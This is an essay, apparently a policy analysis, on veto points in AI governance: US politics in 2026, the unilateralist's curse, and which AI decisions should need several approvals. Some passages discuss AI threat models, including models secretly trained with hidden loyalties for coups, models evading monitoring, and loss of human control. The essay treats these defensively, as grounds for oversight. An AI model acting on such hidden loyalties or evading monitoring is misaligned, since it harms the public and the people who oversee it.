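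Vetoes bind only people who need someone else's consent to act. A president can issue an order without it, and so can a company releasing a model. Critics conclude that veto points restrain Congress, the slowest actor, and leave the fastest ones free. Defenders can answer that the remedy is to add checks on presidents and companies, not to remove checks from Congress. But most such checks would require a new law, which would have to get past the veto points in Congress.

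Judges will make some of the decisions instead, as Tsebelis would expect. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that a federal chief judge in California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave the courts to work out how to regulate AI.

### Promises instead of laws

Trump has also used executive action to add some oversight. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Companies can decline, as Newsday (2026) reported. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

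PPC Land (2026) compares the arrangement to a Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Because a president had created that requirement, the next one could revoke it without anyone else's approval. A law would have been much harder to pass but also much harder to repeal. The review is also less public than a bill. In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews so that Congress could draw on it when writing a law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

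On September 29, 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It gave no dates, but in December the White House announced some for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

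| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

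The accord adds reviewers but no veto player. Its commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor who finds a model dangerous can tell the company but has no legal power under the accord to stop the release.

The accord did have the advantage of speed. If the companies meet its deadlines, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Congress has passed no comparable requirement in the two years since Newsom's veto. The companies gained most, because they kept the final decision over their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The accord's text allows for future laws, but the vice president used the signing to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in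 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

### What could get through the next Congress

Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this favors light regulation, because Trump would veto anything heavier.

Tsebelis's model gives the same answer. Suppose AI rules range in strictness from 0, where companies release models without permission, to 10, where every model needs approval. Suppose also that Trump's ideal point is 1 and the new Congress's is 6. If the status quo is 0, Trump will accept nothing stricter than 2, so Congress can get rules just under 2. The Republican senators whose votes Democrats need for most bills make no difference if their ideal points lie between Trump's and Congress's.

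In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers.

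The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the November elections, Trahan called instead for federal rules that set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Anyone who thinks the June draft gave developers too much can credit the obstacles in Congress with allowing time to improve it. But Trump wants a national law to limit the states, so he has little reason to sign one that leaves their strictest rules in place. If he refuses, those state laws will remain anyway.

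The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

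Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. It has not become law, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Companies developing advanced AI can continue their work without anyone having to veto the bill, although several of their leaders have called for more government oversight.

The bill's wording gives defenders of veto points an argument. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Read literally, that could cover chatbots already in use. Several rounds of review would give legislators a chance to decide whether they meant this before anyone faced prison for it. But the same veto points would stop a carefully drafted bill that Trump disliked, because better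 drafting would not change the policy he prefers.

### Products that wait for permission

Drug regulation shows that the effect of a veto point can depend heavily on what happens when an official does nothing. Under an American law of 1938, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more evidence, which kept the drug off the American market until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects.

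Kelsey had to keep objecting to get that result. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, barring companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it. The bill had been in trouble in the Senate until newspapers reported the thalidomide story that July, and it became law in October. This fits Callander and Martin's finding that legislatures respond quickly to a sudden crisis, but it is less encouraging about harms that must be prevented before a crisis occurs.

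Nuclear power began as a federal monopoly, and in 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors if they obtained licenses. Lawmakers were loosening a prohibition, whereas with AI they would be restricting an industry that already exists.

The veto players in the earlier example would reach a very different result if they started from a prohibition:

| Rules if no law passes | Trump accepts | Congress accepts | Both accept | Congress proposes |
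|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, release without permission | between 0 and 2 | anything above 0 | between 0 and 2 | just under 2 |
| 10, approval for every model | anything below 10 | between 2 and 10 | between 2 and 10 | 6 |

Both sides have the same preferences in the two rows. If companies can release models freely, Trump's veto keeps the rules light. If every model already needs approval, he would rather accept 6 than stay at 10, so Congress gets what it wants. The veto points favor whichever side prefers the existing default, and Congress never voted on the current default for AI.

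Casar said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". This supports binding rules, but not necessarily prior approval. American carmakers certify their own cars without waiting for a regulator to approve each model, but they must meet federal safety standards and can be forced to recall cars that don't. Regulators who must approve products in advance also make mistakes, such as keeping a useful medicine from patients.

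The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to submit their plans before starting development and to get approval at the end. The pause would continue until the new department had finished its rules. If the Senate were slow to confirm the department's head, or Congress held back the department's budget, advanced AI development would stay on hold. Companies that now benefit from delay in Congress would then need it to act quickly.

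## Which decisions about advanced AI should need several approvals?

Because companies can build and release models without permission, each developer decides alone whether its next step is safe. If several could take the same dangerous step, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if everyone involved wants what is best for all.

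### When any one of ten developers can go ahead

Suppose ten developers are considering a dangerous step, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If any of them can take the step alone, there is about a 40 percent chance that someone will.

Giving each developer a veto creates the opposite problem. If all ten must agree to a safe step and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the group loses about 40 percent of safe steps. Bostrom and colleagues also recognize that one person's mistake can spoil something good that the others want to do. The table shows what happens when the number of required approvals falls between these extremes.

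| Approvals required, out of ten | Dangerous steps that go ahead | Safe steps that the group blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | almost none |
| 2 | 9 percent | almost none |
| 3 | 1 percent | almost none |
| 6 | almost none | almost none |
| 8 | almost none | 1 percent |
| 9 | almost none | 9 percent |
| 10 | almost none | 40 percent |

These figures assume that developers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful, since they read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose each still has a 5 percent chance of error, but most of it comes from a 4 percent chance that a flawed test misleads all ten. If any developer can go ahead alone, the chance of a false approval is now only 14 percent, so the curse is weaker. But extra approvals are also less useful, because the chance never falls below 4 percent even if all ten must agree.

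The curse is also weaker when the danger is obvious, so the worrying steps are those whose harm is hard to see beforehand. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of a step's value is its true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each of ten developers has a 16 percent chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 1 percent.

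Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding lower, and developers could likewise demand stronger evidence before they act. If each of the ten developers cut its chance of error to 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of them errs would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent.

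Developers could also share what they know. In the example where the true value is −1, a group that acted on the average of its ten estimates would make the wrong decision less than 0.1 percent of the time. But competitors have reasons to keep their evidence secret. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one internal measure of the company's progress, he acknowledged that it would give rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

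Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position would not act. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, history does not clearly support this principle. Many people who ignored the consensus of their time turned out to be right. The objection is strong when others can correct a mistake, as they can when a scientist publishes a bad theory, but weaker when the mistake is hard to undo. Australian farmers, for example, are still fighting the descendants of about two dozen rabbits released there in 1859.

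### How sure should reviewers be?

Drug regulators face a similar tradeoff between false approvals and false rejections. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Lowering that chance without enlarging the trial means rejecting more drugs that do work.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the US burden of disease to weigh the harm of these two mistakes. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they found a best threshold of between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. The usual standard is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

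The same reasoning applies to AI, with the same arithmetic as Hamilton's veto. If a safe step brings a gain *G* and an unsafe one a loss *L*, reviewers can accept a probability of up to *G*/(*G* + *L*) that the step is unsafe. That limit is 10 percent if the loss would be nine times the gain, and 0.1 percent if it would be 999 times the gain.

Regulators can set one of these error rates in advance in a drug trial, but nobody knows how often reviewers of advanced AI would be wrong. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and regulators can withdraw it, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who never used the system and might be permanent. These differences support stricter rules for some AI decisions, but not the same standard for everything a developer does.

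Four decisions show how much the answer can vary:

| Decision | Can people undo it? | Possible harm | How independent could reviewers be? | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Misuse by anyone who downloads it | Fairly, since outsiders can test the finished model | Usually modest |
| Starting a much stronger training run | Usually, if the model stays secure | Unknown until the model exists | Less, since they must rely on forecasts | Large if rivals don't wait |
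| Letting AI build its successor | Perhaps less with each generation | Loss of human control | Less, if AI does much of the checking | Large if rivals don't wait |
| Giving AI or a small group permanent control | No | Loss of self-government | Very little, if those gaining power choose the reviewers | Small |

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can copy the model, run it in private and train away its safeguards. The unilateralist's curse applies well to the decision to publish weights, because developers in several countries can publish their own, and one release makes a model available to everyone.

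Waiting to publish a model's weights also does relatively little harm. A developer can sell access to the model through its own servers, see how customers misuse it, and publish the weights later if the problems look manageable. Researchers and small companies would still lose something, since they often need the weights to study a model closely or adapt it to their own work.

Blocking a model's release does little good if another developer has already published a comparable one. Reviewers should therefore ask how much the release would add to what people can already do. An American veto would not bind foreign developers, so it would be most useful for models well ahead of anything published elsewhere.

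Under those conditions, there is a good case for requiring several approvals from reviewers who use different tests. If approval required, say, four of five reviewers, no single reviewer could block a decision. For an ordinary small model, the burden of this procedure would probably outweigh its benefits.

### Limiting how strong the next model can be

A training run is easier to reverse than a release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. A developer can also finish a model and decide not to release it.

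An AI model can do harm even if the company never releases it, since thieves could steal it or it could do damage while employees use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes a law that would apply before release. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and it would limit AI's role in improving itself and the pace of the most advanced work in general.

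As Parekh describes the plan, government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but now prefers to stop models that reach a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward companies for improving their safeguards. Parekh calls the result something close to a license to train.

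OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed similar limits on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent judges the safeguards, but Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal includes no government role or enforcement.

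Any such limit needs a measure of how capable a model is. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. He proposes that companies agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring what AI does.

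In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for doing tasks well. According to Kaplan's figures, as given in a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's general measure of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

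Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily evade the limit by training a model in a way that worsens its perplexity but not its abilities. The third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers held back by the limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

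A limit on perplexity might at most halve the speed of AI progress, according to a rough estimate based on Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with published weights and the same perplexity, ability grew about half as fast as it did among the best published models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. The estimate assumes that the same holds for the leading companies' models. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, particularly if companies responded by putting all their effort into other methods.

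Halving the speed would still be a large effect for a single rule. Kaplan's objections are a strong case against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed it alongside other measurements. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two proposals are compatible, though every added measure gives companies and regulators more to argue about.

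Reviewers of a training run have to judge a model that does not exist yet, so requiring many approvals at this stage may mostly add more guesses. It seems better to let one qualified agency stop a run, with several independent groups informing its decision, and to test the model again before the company uses it widely.

### Letting AI build its successor

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and trains a better system, which then does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point, although its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

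If a new model turns out badly, its developer can go back to an older one. This may become harder as AI does more of the development work, because people will understand less about how each system was made. A fault could also pass from one generation to the next before anyone noticed it.

Amodei's plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurd and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

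Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI started improving itself, it would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. People could learn much more about how to control these systems during the longer delay.

The value of a wait depends on what reviewers can find during it. Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster as bad as losing 20,000 days of progress, and reviewers would catch a tenth of the disastrous models in 14 days and half of them in 60. A 14-day wait would then save an average of 20 days of progress, and a 60-day wait would save 100. The longer wait is better because its net gain is 40 days rather than 6. If the chance of disaster were only 0.5 percent, the savings would fall to 10 and 50 days,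 and both waits would delay progress by more than they saved. Nobody knows the real figures, so the first waits should be used partly to measure how quickly reviewers find serious faults.

The reviewers also need to be independent of the company and of the model. A company under commercial pressure may be too ready to approve its own work, and an AI system that checks its successor may have the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with about as much access as the company's internal risk teams have. They would check safety practices and report incidents, but would have no veto. Using several organizations should reduce shared errors, though all of them would depend on access to the same company's systems.

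A binding veto is easier to justify for this decision than for an ordinary training run, because a mistake could make it harder for people to correct later mistakes. But the rule would need to define how much help from AI counts as building a successor. AI already writes code for its developers, so banning all such help would stop much of their ordinary work.

### Control that nobody can take back

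In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try. Today even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. With AI that could do this work, they would no longer need those people's cooperation.

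Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 100 officials, each of whom has a 2 percent chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 percent. One refusal may not stop a coup, but it can warn others. Reluctant soldiers and police helped to defeat Yoon's martial law in South Korea. If 100 copies of the same AI model replaced the officials, they would probably all give the same answer, so the chance of any refusal would be close to 2 percent.

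Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader might openly commission AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass its hidden loyalty on to the successors it helped to build. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

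A government should need several approvals to give AI systems control over weapons, and a company should need them to decide who may command its strongest models. These approvals have to come before a coup begins, because people carrying one out don't ask for consent. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI systems assisting coups, outside audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several bodies.

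A government or company might also give AI permanent control, perhaps believing that the AI would govern better. Altman and Brockman warn that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its builders align it perfectly. The usual argument against strict vetoes is weak here because delay does little harm. People can let AI run a power grid or a hospital and keep the right to replace it. Refusing to make the arrangement permanent would hurt them only if permanence itself brought a large benefit.

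An absolute veto, held by several bodies independent of one another, is therefore easier to justify for giving AI permanent control than for any of the other decisions. It would resemble the House of Lords' veto over bills to extend a parliament's life. The weakness of such a veto is that control can pass gradually, without anyone proposing to give it up. An agency might rely on AI for one task after another until nobody was left who could do the work. To prevent this, a government would need to keep enough trained people and regularly test whether they could take over.

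### Would the largest companies benefit?

Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. He argues that large AI companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of that revenue on the test, while a company with $20 million would spend half.

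Limiting the rules to the most capable models would answer much of this objection, because few startups can afford to train such models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and alter. A rule that covers those models would prevent more misuse but also impose more of the burdens Sacks describes.

Sacks also argued in September that companies could slow down without Washington's permission, as Bolt (2026) recounts in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause show that they can. But a company that waits alone does not stop the others, and it may lose customers to them. Amodei therefore argues for a law, which he says is the only way to ensure that everyone complies.

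The suspicion is still reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A leading company could welcome a rule that kept its competitors behind it. Lawmakers can guard against this by giving the veto to people the industry neither pays nor chooses, and by requiring that newcomers' models be judged by the same published tests as market leaders' models.

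A government could also use its veto to serve its own interests. A president who could stop any training run might use that power to punish a company or demand special access to its models, which would increase the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Publishing the reasons for a veto and allowing a quick appeal to a court would help too, although some evidence about dangerous capabilities would have to stay confidential.

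### What waiting would cost

Amodei (2026), who argues for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also writes there that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year worldwide, so if a 60-day wait delayed a cure by the same amount, about 1.6 million people would die who could have lived.

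One wait would probably cause fewer deaths than estimated, because researchers could keep using existing models and much of the time it takes to develop a treatment goes into trials and manufacturing. But even if the estimate is right, more than 8 billion people are alive, so the wait would save as many lives as were lost if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by about one in 5,000. The argument from medicine is therefore a serious reason to avoid useless delays, but it does not outweigh a delay that reduces the chance of such a disaster by more than this small amount.

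The harder objection is that waiting might not reduce the danger. If a careful developer has a six-month lead and waits 90 days before each new generation, rivals who don't wait will catch up after two generations. The most dangerous systems would then come from the developers who cared least about safety. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while still restricting Chinese access to advanced chips.

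A national law would bind domestic rivals, which matters because the leading American companies are also racing one another, but it would not bind foreign ones. The length of a required wait should therefore depend partly on how far behind foreign rivals are and whether they agree to wait too. Foreign competition is a better argument for a short, adjustable wait than for no rule, unless the lead is so small that any delay would lose it.

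Advanced AI can also help people defend themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack takes too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers set up an emergency review group in response. If nobody had trained the models, an attacker might have found the weakness first. This is a reason to let some training continue while holding back release, so that defenders can prepare.

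In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against relying on approvals. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, than try to keep powerful models in a few hands. In their example, a model often can't tell whether the person requesting an email intends to deceive someone, so an email filter may be a better place to stop fraud than the model.

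They also argue that restricting who may build powerful AI can make society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect everyone at once, and the companies gain a great deal of power. The restrictions would also become harder to enforce as equally capable AI became cheaper to build.

This argument is strong for most misuse. Better filters, secure software and disease surveillance work against attackers whatever model they use, including foreign models that no American reviewer could block. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change looks less reliable now that AI does so much of the work of developing AI, since a company can adopt its own models long before the rest of the economy does. Resilience also requires that people can still recover afterward, so it is a good alternative to a veto on releasing a somewhat better chatbot, but it offers little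 protection if the people or systems causing the harm can prevent anyone from replacing them.
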